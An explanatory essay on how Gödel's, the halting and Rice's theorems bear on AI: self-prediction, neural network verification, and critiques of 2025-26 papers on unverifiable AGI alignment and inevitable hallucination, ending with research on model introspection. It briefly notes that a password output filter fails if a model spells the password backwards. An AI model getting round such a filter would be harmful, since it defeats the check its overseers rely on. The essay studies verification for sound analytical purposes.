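Lloyd adapts the halting proof to decision-making programs that have no deadline. The adapted proof shows that no method, even with unlimited time, can determine for every such program and input whether the program will reach a decision and what that decision will be. Any general method must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

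Svozil explains why running a program for a very long time cannot, in general, show that it will never halt. For each length n, some program of at most n symbols runs longest before halting. If we could calculate that running time, or any larger number, for every n, we would know how long to wait and could solve the halting problem. So no program can calculate such a number for every n. The longest running times grow faster than any function that a program can compute.

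The halting problem concerns all programs, but it also limits how well a single program can predict itself if that program can run any other. A Python interpreter, for example, runs whatever Python program a user gives it. If it could always predict whether it would finish, it could solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This limit doesn't apply to a thermostat, which does so little that anyone can list everything it will ever do.

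### Three questions for one robot

A hypothetical household robot answers questions by displaying "yes" or "no". It always does the chores it has said it will do and skips those it has said it won't. At night it runs calculations for its owner.

The owner asks the robot, "Will you answer this question with 'no'?" Either answer is wrong because of the same feedback as in Wolpert's proof, so a faster processor or a complete copy of its own code would not help the robot. It can avoid a mistake only by displaying nothing.

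Next the owner asks, "Will you clean the kitchen tomorrow?" The robot's answer again affects what it does, but this time either answer would come true. The robot doesn't need to simulate its own future, and a simulation couldn't identify a single correct answer. It has to choose on other grounds, such as whether the kitchen is dirty, so predicting what it will do amounts to deciding what to do.

The last question is "Will the number you calculate tonight end in 1?" The robot's answer won't change the calculation, so the difficulty is how long it takes to find the answer. If the task is to multiply together a million sevens, the robot can use a shortcut. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, and a million is divisible by 4, so the answer is yes. If the task is to scramble a number a billion times with some complicated function, there may be no shortcut, and the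 robot may not know the answer until it has finished. No method can tell, for every program the robot might run, whether that program will ever finish, however much time is allowed.

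## Do the theorems apply to a neural network?

The household robot ran a program that somebody had written, but a chatbot's behaviour depends mostly on billions of weights set by training. No file lists the axioms it reasons from, so we need to match it with a formal system before we can apply Gödel's theorems to it.

### Finding a formal system for a chatbot

Suppose we show a language model sentences of arithmetic, each in a new conversation, and ask "Is this true?" We record whichever answer, "yes" or "no", the model gives the higher probability. Let S be the set of sentences that get a "yes". A program can list S by running the model on every sentence that fits in its context window.

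S is not yet a formal system, because the model may accept A and "if A then C" but reject C. We can turn it into one by treating the sentences in S as axioms and adding the rules of logic. Chalmers cites a lemma by the logician William Craig showing that any machine has a matching formal system, though sometimes only after we add all the logical consequences of what the machine accepts.

Those consequences can make the match useless. Suppose the model accepts the axioms of Robinson arithmetic (Q) but also accepts "57 × 43 = 2,441". Q can prove that the product is 2,451, so the new system is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, which the model itself may still reject every time. Any other model that accepts those axioms and makes one such mistake matches the same system, however good it is at mathematics.

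If S were consistent and included the axioms of Q, the first incompleteness theorem would apply. The matching system would have a Gödel sentence that does not follow from S, so the model would not accept it. But a model with a finite context window already accepts no truth that is too long to fit. The Gödel sentence would probably be too long, because it has to specify S, and the obvious way to do that is to include all the model's weights.

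There is also no single S. Rewording the question can change some of the answers, and so can anything the user typed earlier in the conversation. Chatbots usually choose at random among likely words, so the same sentence may get "yes" today and "no" tomorrow.

Gödel's theorems are about fixed systems, and a system that can withdraw its claims can do things that a fixed one can't. For example, a program could start by claiming that every program runs forever, then run them all a few steps at a time and withdraw the claim for any that halts. It would make many mistakes, but its position on each program would eventually be right and stay right. No sound formal system proves exactly the claims that are never withdrawn, because if one did, a computer could use it to list all the programs that never halt and so solve the halting problem. But nobody can tell in general whether a claim that is still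 standing will later be withdrawn.

### The model and the proof checker

People often use language models with Lean, a proof assistant that does meet the theorems' hypotheses. Users write mathematical statements and proofs in Lean's formal language, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks every inference. Lean has fixed axioms and rules and more than enough arithmetic, and mathematicians believe it is consistent. If they are right, Lean cannot prove its own consistency.

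*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that the two programs work well together because language models are good at proposing plausible proofs and the kernel rejects incorrect ones, so nobody needs to trust the proposals. A proof either compiles in Lean or it doesn't, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) puts it, and developers have used this clear result to train models to write proofs. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

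Lean's limits apply to every proof the kernel accepts, no matter which model wrote it. If Lean is consistent and the model may not add axioms, no model, however capable, can get the kernel to accept a proof of Lean's consistency. No theorem prevents a system from stating something it cannot prove, so the model can still write "Lean is consistent" in a chat window, and it will probably be right.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

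In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of the halting problem to other questions about programs. His theorem covers behavioural properties, which depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, suppose a program R could tell whether any given program ever outputs the word "password". We could then find out whether a program p halts on an input x:

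1. Write a program q that ignores its own input, runs p on x without displaying anything, and then outputs "password".
2. If p halts on x, q outputs "password". If p runs forever, q never outputs anything.
3. Run R on q. Its answer also tells us whether p halts on x.

No program solves the halting problem, so R cannot exist. The general proof shows in the same way that, for any other behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, no program can decide which programs have it.

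The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "password". It also does not cover whether a program stops within a thousand steps, which we can find out by running it. Nor does it rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know".

It also does not follow that a particular program must be wrong, or silent, about its own behaviour. This Python program correctly states that it halts:

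```
print("This program halts.")
```

A program that prints "This program never halts" and then loops forever also outputs a true statement about itself. Neither program analyses its own code. The programmer knew what each would do and chose the sentence to match.

Rice's theorem is about methods that work for all programs, so it does not prevent anyone from proving something about a single program. Buono (2026) reads more into the theorem, arguing in *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* that it would block a certified proof that a particular program solves a famous hard problem quickly.

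### Networks with a fixed input length

The programs in Rice's proof may run forever, but a forward pass of a neural network always ends after a known number of steps. If the input length is limited, there are finitely many inputs, so we can answer any question about the network's behaviour by trying them all.

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and reads 1,000 of them at a time. To find out whether "password" is ever its most probable next word, we can run it on every possible input. This method always finishes and gives the right answer. But there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the inputs were two tokens long, there would be 2.5 billion of them, which a data centre could run.

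In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in a version that reads a text and returns a single number. They ask whether any text, with no limit on its length, makes a given network return 1.

- If texts can have any length and the network calculates with unlimited precision, no algorithm can decide this for every network. The same is true if the precision grows slowly with the length of the text.
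- If texts have a maximum length, an algorithm can decide it.
- If the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do, an algorithm can decide it even for texts of any length.

In the last case the network has only finitely many ways to mark a word's position, so the marks eventually repeat. But Sälzer and colleagues also prove that the computation required can grow exponentially with the network's size. They conclude that exact, fully automatic methods are impractical for such networks in general.

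### How hard is it to verify a network?

Verification tools reason about whole ranges of inputs at once instead of trying every input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks made of ReLU nodes, which calculate a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. It argues that deciding whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a given range is NP-complete. That means a proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

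Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not-c", and the task is to set each letter to 0 (false) or 1 (true) so that every condition holds. If the three parts of a condition have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, a ReLU node can be used to calculate

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result for each condition is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these results, so with 20 conditions, it can output 20 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

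A network also accepts fractions as inputs, so the proof needs an extra component that forces each input x to be close to 0 or 1. For a small number ε, this component calculates max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε). The original proof requires the result to be between 0 and ε, but this allows x = ½, which gives 0. Requiring the result to be exactly ε fixes this, since only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer, and for those whose weights take only three different values.

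NP-completeness is about the hardest cases, and many useful cases are easier. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, each of which either outputs 0 or doesn't, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. But restricting the inputs often settles whether a node outputs 0, and the tool could ignore many of the remaining nodes.

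Tools have improved a lot since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the rest. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and similar numbers). The tools had to prove that small changes to an image would not change the label the network gave it.

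Current language models are still far out of reach. A model with seven billion weights is about 50 times as large as that image classifier, and the calculations in a transformer are also harder to bound than those in ReLU nodes. The image transformers in one of the competition's benchmarks had at most 76,000 parameters, and the competition's text classifiers had only about 4,000. The text classifiers sorted sentences that a language model had already converted into lists of numbers, and the tools did not verify the language model itself.

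Researchers are working on several of these obstacles. Standard verification methods need to fit all their data into one processor's memory, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over several processors (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). Huang, Wei and colleagues calculate tighter bounds for transformers and can verify many cases that earlier methods could not (*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, 2026). Somani instead checks claims about the part of a transformer that carries out one task, for a finite set of inputs (*Towards Verifiable Transformers*, 2026). *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still describes verification of whole language models as a goal.

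Even a successful proof may not fully cover the network that people run. Many verification methods treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round numbers at each step. Ladner and colleagues note that whether an input very close to the boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on details of how a computer runs the network. For language models, it is also hard to specify what to prove. Nobody has an agreed way to express "the advice is not dangerous" in numbers, which is easy to do for "the label stays the same".

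### Agents that can write to files

The enumeration argument assumes a fixed input length and a limited number of forward passes. An AI agent can continue for much longer, writing notes to a file, reading them back later and running other programs. With unlimited storage and time, such an agent could do everything a Turing machine can. The network would serve as the table of instructions and the files as the tape.

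Like the Python interpreter, the agent can then run any program a user gives it, so whether it will finish is again undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can predict it for every request. Rice's theorem also applies, for instance to whether the agent will ever write "password" to a file.

Real storage is finite, which makes these questions decidable in principle. A deterministic machine with 3 bits of memory and no outside input has only 8 possible states. If it hasn't stopped after 8 steps, it has been in some state twice, so it will repeat itself forever. The same argument works for a computer with a terabyte of storage, but the number of states has more than two trillion digits. If the agent keeps receiving new information from the internet, its state alone no longer determines what it does next.

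Developers can avoid the problem by limiting the number of steps the agent takes, but this does not make its behaviour any easier to predict without running the agent.

### Proofs that there is no short contradiction

A limit on proof length also helps with self-trust. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it cannot prove that no proof in PA ends in a contradiction. But for any particular n, PA can prove that no proof with at most n symbols does, because there are only finitely many candidates to check. With 50 different symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, so a proof that checks every candidate would be hopelessly long even for n = 100.

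In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman asked whether much shorter proofs exist. They do, and Pudlák (2016) reviews the results in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*. For PA and many other theories, the length of the shortest proof is at most some fixed power of n. The method resembles Artemov's. A proof with at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, so PA can define truth for all of them and show that no line is a contradiction.

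The proofs cannot be extremely short either. Let D be a sentence that is true exactly when PA has no proof of D with at most n symbols. If PA had such a proof, D would be false, and PA could also prove that D is false, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, D is true and every proof of it has more than n symbols. D follows by a fairly short argument from a claim that PA has no short contradiction, so proofs of such claims must get longer as n grows. Friedman showed that their length is at least nᵋ for some fixed ε greater than 0.

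Pudlák points out that this gives another proof that PA cannot prove its own consistency. If it could, it could prove the claim for any particular n by substituting that number into the general statement. The length of such a proof would grow only with the number of digits in n, but Friedman's result requires faster growth.

These short proofs could help with the boiler controllers that had to use a weaker system for each successor. Suppose a controller and its successor both reason in PA. The successor will act only if it has a PA-proof of at most a million symbols that the pressure will stay within the limit for the next hour. If the conclusion of such a proof were false, a calculation of limited length would show that, and PA would contain a contradiction below a known length. The controller can prove that PA has no contradiction that short, so it can approve the successor without requiring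 a weaker system. The approval does not extend to longer proofs or to claims about all future time.

A short proof still gives a doubter little reason to trust PA, because it uses PA's own axioms and so assumes most of what the doubter questions. Checking every candidate would give more independent evidence. According to Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, a very weak system is enough for that check. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with n, so the check takes a lot of computation.

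The system the claim is about also matters. Pudlák conjectures that PA has no comparably short proofs for PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also settle a famous open question by showing that NP-complete problems have no fast solutions. Freund and Pakhomov show that PA does have such short proofs if the added axiom is a certain weaker form of Con(PA), even though PA cannot prove that axiom.

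### One case or every case

A language model's claims about its own behaviour can also be limited or general. "I would refuse this request" covers one input, so developers can check it with a single run if they have a second copy of the model and fix the random choices. "I would never reveal the password, whatever anyone types" covers every possible input. One counterexample refutes it, but a billion successful tests cover almost none of the 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs in the earlier example.

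Tests can still support a weaker claim. If a million inputs chosen at random produce no failures, the failure rate for inputs chosen in the same way is very probably below about 3 in a million. This limit doesn't apply when someone is looking for failures, because that person doesn't choose inputs at random.

A programmer can also make a general claim true by design. Suppose the password is "hunter2", and a short program checks everything the model writes and replaces any reply containing that string with "I can't help with that." The combined system can correctly state, "I never output the exact password", and proving this requires no knowledge of the model's weights. But the filter wouldn't stop the model from revealing the password by spelling it backwards.

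## Which published claims about Gödel and AI hold up?

A chatbot with a suitable filter can truthfully state that it never outputs a certain password. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to rule out most such guarantees. They use Gödel's theorems or related results to argue that an AI cannot discover its own limits, that nobody can certify a general AI as safe, or that language models must hallucinate (present false statements as facts).

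Torkel Franzén, who wrote a 2005 book about the uses and abuses of Gödel's theorem, pointed out that a conclusion about anything except arithmetic needs a separate argument, and this applies to claims about AI. He also noted that people apply the theorem to things that are not formal systems, such as the Bible, where it can supply at most an analogy. Panu Raatikainen's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem's exact hypotheses, which one needs in order to check such arguments.

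The recent arguments about AI go wrong in four main ways:

- They read "this system cannot prove it" as "no AI can find it out".
- They read a limit on methods that must work for every program as a limit on one particular program.
- They replace sentences of arithmetic with facts about a system's internal states.
- They offer an analogy as a proof.

### Can an AI derive its own limits?

*A Non-Formulable Theorem*, from September 2026, describes every AI system as a finite set of rules for rewriting symbols. It claims that no such system can "autonomously generate the understanding of its own fundamental limits", though a system can check and use this information if someone provides it. The paper presents this claim as going beyond Gödel's first theorem.

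Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a finite program can contain a complete description of itself. The claim about AI depends on the opposite assumption. It says that a system would need a representation of itself to prove something about its own limits, and that this would create an infinite hierarchy of levels, which a finite system has no room for.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a counterexample. It proves the sentence "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove its Gödel sentence". A program that lists the theorems of PA will eventually print this sentence, although it is not one of the axioms. That meets the paper's definition of originating a statement, which is to output it when neither the statement nor equivalent information was in the input.

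PA cannot prove the statement without the "if". If PA is consistent, it cannot prove of *any* sentence, even 0 = 1, that PA does not prove it, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. This is a real limit, and probably the strongest version of the paper's claim that holds up. But stronger systems can prove the statement without the "if", and a program can assert it without proof.

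The paper has another argument, which uses two rules for simplifying sums:

0 + x → x  
s(x) + y → s(x + y)

Here s means "the next number after". Neither rule applies to a + b if a and b are new symbols, so that expression is stuck. According to the paper, the system can never derive that stuck expressions exist, because its rules act on expressions, not on the rules themselves. However, the paper's main theorem assumes that the system can assign numbers to its own rules and expressions, as Gödel did. "Neither rule applies to this expression" then becomes a statement about numbers that a short calculation can check, and even Robinson arithmetic proves every true statement of that kind. A system with that much arithmetic can therefore prove that stuck expressions exist, contrary to the paper's claim.

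According to an appendix on language models, they probably don't meet the theorem's condition on expressive power, and they are consistent only within a single run, but the limit still applies when a model works with a proof checker. A checker like Lean does have Gödelian limits, but they don't prevent the model from writing down statements the checker can't prove.

So Gödel's first theorem follows from the paper's argument, but the paper's conclusion about AI does not. Language models may still assess their own limits poorly, but we have to test them to find out.

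### What is "recursive self-identification"?

In *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary*, a June 2026 conference paper, Cantone, Omodeo and Savino avoid this mistake. They consider a program that lists only true sentences of arithmetic, and ask for which kinds of sentence such a program could list *all* the true ones. They call this recursive self-identification.

A program can list all the true sentences of the form "some number has this property", if a computer can check the property for any given number. The program tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and lists the sentence when it finds an example. Peano arithmetic (PA) also proves every true sentence of this kind.

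No program that lists only true sentences can list every true sentence of the form "every number has this property". For any such program, the diagonal construction gives a sentence of this form that is true exactly when the program never lists it. If the program listed that sentence, it would be listing a false one, so the sentence must be true and missing from the list, like a Gödel sentence.

These results follow, and Cantone and colleagues say that the results don't strengthen the classical theorems. The name "self-identification" could mislead readers, though. It means only that the program accepts exactly the true sentences of that kind. The program does not identify itself, and it needs no information about its own code.

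The paper also distinguishes two questions that *A Non-Formulable Theorem* treats as one. The first is whether each truth of arithmetic could be established by some convincing argument, perhaps a different one for each truth. The second is whether a single program could list all of those truths. Gödel's theorem shows that no program can, but Cantone and colleagues leave the first question open.

### Must part of a mind be hidden from itself?

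*Knowledge and Information in Epistemic Dynamics* (Manca, 2026) defines a "cognitive system" broadly enough to include both neural networks and logical theories. Such a system has internal and external states, and some of the internal ones are knowledge states. Each knowledge state encodes exactly one state, and never itself. Manca's "epistemic inaccessibility" theorem is that "knowledge cannot completely know itself", meaning that there are always knowledge states that no knowledge state encodes.

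The theorem is false as stated. Suppose a system has just two knowledge states, a and b, and each encodes the other. This system meets every condition in the definition, yet both states are encoded. The proof depends on finding a hidden state among the knowledge states that encode something external, but neither a nor b does.

It holds with two added premises: the system has finitely many knowledge states, and at least one of them encodes something external. If there are ten knowledge states and one encodes the weather, the other nine can encode at most nine of the ten, so at least one remains hidden. Without the first premise, the states could form an endless series in which the first encodes the weather and each later one encodes the state before it, so none would be hidden.

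The repaired theorem is a counting argument, like the one showing that a memory cannot hold a full record of every state it might be in. It also depends on the rule that each knowledge state encodes only one state, which excludes summaries such as "all my sensors are working". The theorem gives little reason to think any particular fact about an AI's internal states must be hidden from the AI.

Manca also tries to derive Gödel's first theorem from epistemic inaccessibility. This time the knowledge states are the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA), and the theorem Prov(⌜A⌝) encodes A. Whenever PA proves A, it also proves Prov(⌜A⌝), so every theorem has another theorem that encodes it, and none is hidden. PA is therefore a second counterexample. Calling theorems "internal states" doesn't connect Gödel's result to minds, and here it doesn't reproduce the result either.

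The paper also gives a separate proof of Gödel's theorem from the undecidability of the halting problem. The conclusion is right, but one step is wrong. Manca infers that there must be a particular number for which no algorithm can decide whether it belongs to a certain set. But only an infinite collection of yes-or-no questions can be undecidable, because any single question has a trivial algorithm that just prints the correct answer.

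### Can anyone verify that a general AI is safe?

Confusing a whole collection with one of its members matters more in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026). Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of general AI infallibly, completely and fast enough to be usable. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out a method that decides a behavioural property for every program, and on two further results.

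Gödel's first theorem implies that, for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, some safe programs can't be proved safe in that system. For example, Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove the safety of a program that does something dangerous only if it finds a PA proof of 0 = 1. This part of the argument is correct, but it doesn't show that any program people want to use is like this.

The other result is a 1950 theorem by the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot, which Gumbau Mezquita uses against the idea that finite hardware avoids the problem. No program can list all the sentences of logic that hold in every finite structure. For any Turing machine, we can write a sentence describing a finite table of its steps that ends with the machine halting. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when the machine halts, so the sentence's negation holds in every finite structure exactly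 when the machine never halts. A program that could list all such sentences could therefore list every machine that never halts, which would solve the halting problem.

It follows that no method can certify safety for all possible finite computers, but a company checking its own data centre doesn't need such a method. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one finite system, although the search may take far too long.

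The paper's most distinctive argument is about AI systems that rewrite themselves. It models a round of self-modification as a fixed procedure that turns each program into its successor. Under certain conditions, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether a round changes its safety status. The paper concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and it describes such a system as no longer general.

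That conclusion does not follow. We can call a program safe if it returns a number for every input and never returns 13, and suppose that each round of self-modification adds 1 to all its outputs.

1. A program that never answers anything is unsafe, and so is its successor. The program that always answers 12 is safe, but its successor always answers 13. These facts meet the theorem's conditions, so no algorithm can tell for every program whether a round preserves its status.
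2. The program that always answers 20 becomes one that always answers 21, then 22, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, and it is plainly safe forever.

This system is trivial, but the point also applies to capable ones. If every version of an agent must run behind the same password filter, "never outputs the exact password" stays true through any number of rewrites. Gumbau Mezquita counts such shields as a sacrifice of generality. Here the agent gives up the ability to output one string and to remove the filter.

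The paper also argues that supervision by other AIs leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI must be a general AI itself. Lean's kernel is a counterexample to that premise, since it checks proofs from models far more capable than it is. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar scheme, in which an AI must attach a proof of safety to each action. Under this scheme, the AI can't take a safe action if the proof is too long for the checker.

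Another theorem in the paper shows that if a verifier judges a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, the system can behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. A verifier that reads the program isn't limited in this way. For example, anyone who reads "always answer 20" knows what the program will do on every input.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that the results don't show self-modifying systems to be unsafe, and that whether a particular system fails is an empirical question. The pessimism about verification may also be justified for practical reasons, since current tools are still far from being able to verify large language models.

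### Must language models hallucinate?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, conclude that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". Their first proof uses the diagonal construction.

1. List the language models, including every stage of their training, and number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. Number all possible questions in the same way.
2. Define the "true" answer to question 0 as something other than what model 0 answers, the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 answers, and so on.
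3. Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong.

Suppose question 5 is "Is Paris the capital of France?" and model 5 answers "yes". The proof's "true" answer is then "no", so model 5 counts as hallucinating even though it is right about France. The proof shows that some possible assignment of answers makes every model on the list wrong about something, but not that the actual answers do.

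The proof doesn't even rule out a perfect model for the invented facts. A computer can work out the "true" answers by running the listed models and changing their outputs, so some program that isn't on the list answers every question "correctly".

A second theorem extends the result to infinitely many errors per model, with the same weakness. Its proof also contains a small mistake. It chooses which model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so it contradicts each model only once. This is easy to fix by going through the models in the order 0, then 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2, and so on.

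Another of their theorems concerns real facts, namely which programs halt. If a model that always answered "yes" or "no" were wrong in only finitely many cases, a programmer could correct those cases with a table and solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The model must therefore be wrong infinitely often. This argument is valid if the model has to answer every question and can accept questions of any length.

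Without the first of these premises, the model can avoid error by running each program for a limited time, then answering "it halts" if the program has halted and "I don't know" otherwise. Mohsin and colleagues describe refusing to answer as a sign of incompleteness, but an admission of ignorance is not a hallucination, and here it is a true statement about the system. Without the second premise, there are only finitely many questions, and a table could in principle hold all the right answers.

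There are better reasons to expect language models to keep making things up. Mohsin and colleagues point out that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and that many benchmarks score an admission of uncertainty the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* describes a statistical result that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024. If a model is calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match how often it is right, it must hallucinate at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. Their result depends on how the model learns and has nothing to do with undecidable sentences.

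### Gödel as an analogy

The same paper summarises an argument by Banerjee and colleagues that does cite Gödel. They hold that a language model cannot verify its responses because its training set is incomplete. If that is a fair summary, the argument uses "incomplete" in two senses. A training set is incomplete because it lacks some facts, but in Gödel's theorem the word means that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove some statement in its own language.

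*A Non-Formulable Theorem* makes a similar leap when it applies its result to gene networks and economic models. An economic model may well fail to predict some market failure, but that would be because its assumptions about markets are wrong or leave something out, which no theorem about arithmetic can show.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* uses Gödel only as an analogy. It treats a model's components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge. When the components compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining their bids can meet four requirements at once: report the knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the components supplied, keep every relevant component involved, and give the best available answer. These requirements need not conflict when the components don't compete over the same facts.

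The paper also works through a tiny transformer that completes "The quick brown". It divides the calculation into four parts and gives each part a larger penalty the less probability that part alone gave to the actual next word. The four penalties add up to 5.563 more than the penalty for the combined prediction. The paper treats this gap as a sign of extra confidence, but the model gives its highest probability, 31.6%, to the correct word, "fox".

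Every such model has a gap of this kind, whether its answer is right or wrong. The gap also changes if we count two of the parts as one, even though the output stays the same. The paper states both points and says that its theorems do not show the output to be false. Its title suggests a stronger result, but the theorems do follow from their stated assumptions, and they do not depend on the comparison with Gödel.

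## What limits language models' predictions of their own behaviour?

No incompleteness theorem determines how well a particular language model can predict its own behaviour, so researchers have to test it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used two separate conversations. In one, they asked the model to imagine getting a prompt such as "Complete this sentence: Near the summits of Mount", and to state the second letter of the answer it would give. In the other, they gave the model the prompt itself. If the model predicted "u" and then wrote "Fuji", the prediction was correct.

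The second conversation starts afresh, so the model's prediction cannot affect what it writes there. This removes the feedback that lets a contrarian make a forecast fail, so a correct prediction always exists, or correct probabilities if the model chooses its words at random. A contrarian could still work out the prediction there and do the opposite, but an ordinary request to complete a sentence gives a model no reason to. Whether the model can find the correct prediction depends on what it has learned and how much it can compute.

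### A second model as a trained observer

Models did poorly in early tests of whether they could predict their own behaviour. In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of tests of what models know about themselves. In one task, the model has to predict which of two decision rules it would use in a situation where both apply equally well. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), every model Laine's team tested did only marginally better than chance.

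The models Binder and colleagues tested were also bad at predicting their own behaviour at first. They did about as well as a baseline of always predicting a model's most common answer to that kind of question. For example, if a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, anyone can predict "even" and be right 80% of the time without reading the sequence. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on datasets that were not included in the training.

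The examples alone might explain this improvement, since anyone who studies enough of a model's answers can learn its habits. To test this, a second model was trained on the same examples. If the first model still predicts itself better, that suggests privileged access, a way of learning about itself that an outside observer lacks. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, reached 31.8% after training on Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama trained on GPT-4o's behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples did not close the gap.

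The advantage disappeared when the models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found the same with far more varied questions. They had AI agents look for surprising behaviour in a model and test possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after an agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained two small models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict this about the other. Training improved the predictions, but models trained to predict the other did as well as models trained to predict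 themselves.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe a model's internal procedures. Each model learned to explain itself better than other models could explain it, even when the others were more capable. However, the other models did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining.

### Self-knowledge or similarity?

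A model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, which could give it an advantage in predicting its own behaviour even without privileged access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this with pairs of sentences like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They measured a model's preference by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, and also by asking it which sentence was better English.

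Across 21 open models, answers and probabilities both usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but they often disagreed about particular pairs of sentences. Their agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues then compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model, including near twins that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The match was closer between more similar models, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result.

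GPT-4o and Llama are very different models, so a near twin of Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama did. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, first working out "Fuji" internally and then picking out the "u". A near twin would also work out "Fuji", so self-simulation fits the results on similarity. Self-simulation can produce accurate predictions without requiring a model to inspect its own workings.

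A model's guess about itself can also come from evidence that anyone could read. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had a model write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether the model's sampling temperature was high or low. This setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They counted a correct answer as a modest form of introspection because the temperature had influenced the sentence and the sentence had influenced the answer.

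Song, Lederman and colleagues (*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, 2025) object that a model inferring its sampling temperature from its own text is like a person waking up, reading a thermometer that someone else has used on them, and reporting a fever. They had four models write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at many temperatures, then judge whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. These guesses were no better than chance, and no better than another model's guesses from the same prompt and sentence.

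Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that current models do have privileged access, even without special training. They used four tasks:

- predict one of the first ten words of an answer;
- predict which side it will take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it;
- work out which of five similar questions led to a given answer;
- write clues from which a fresh copy of the model can guess a secret word.

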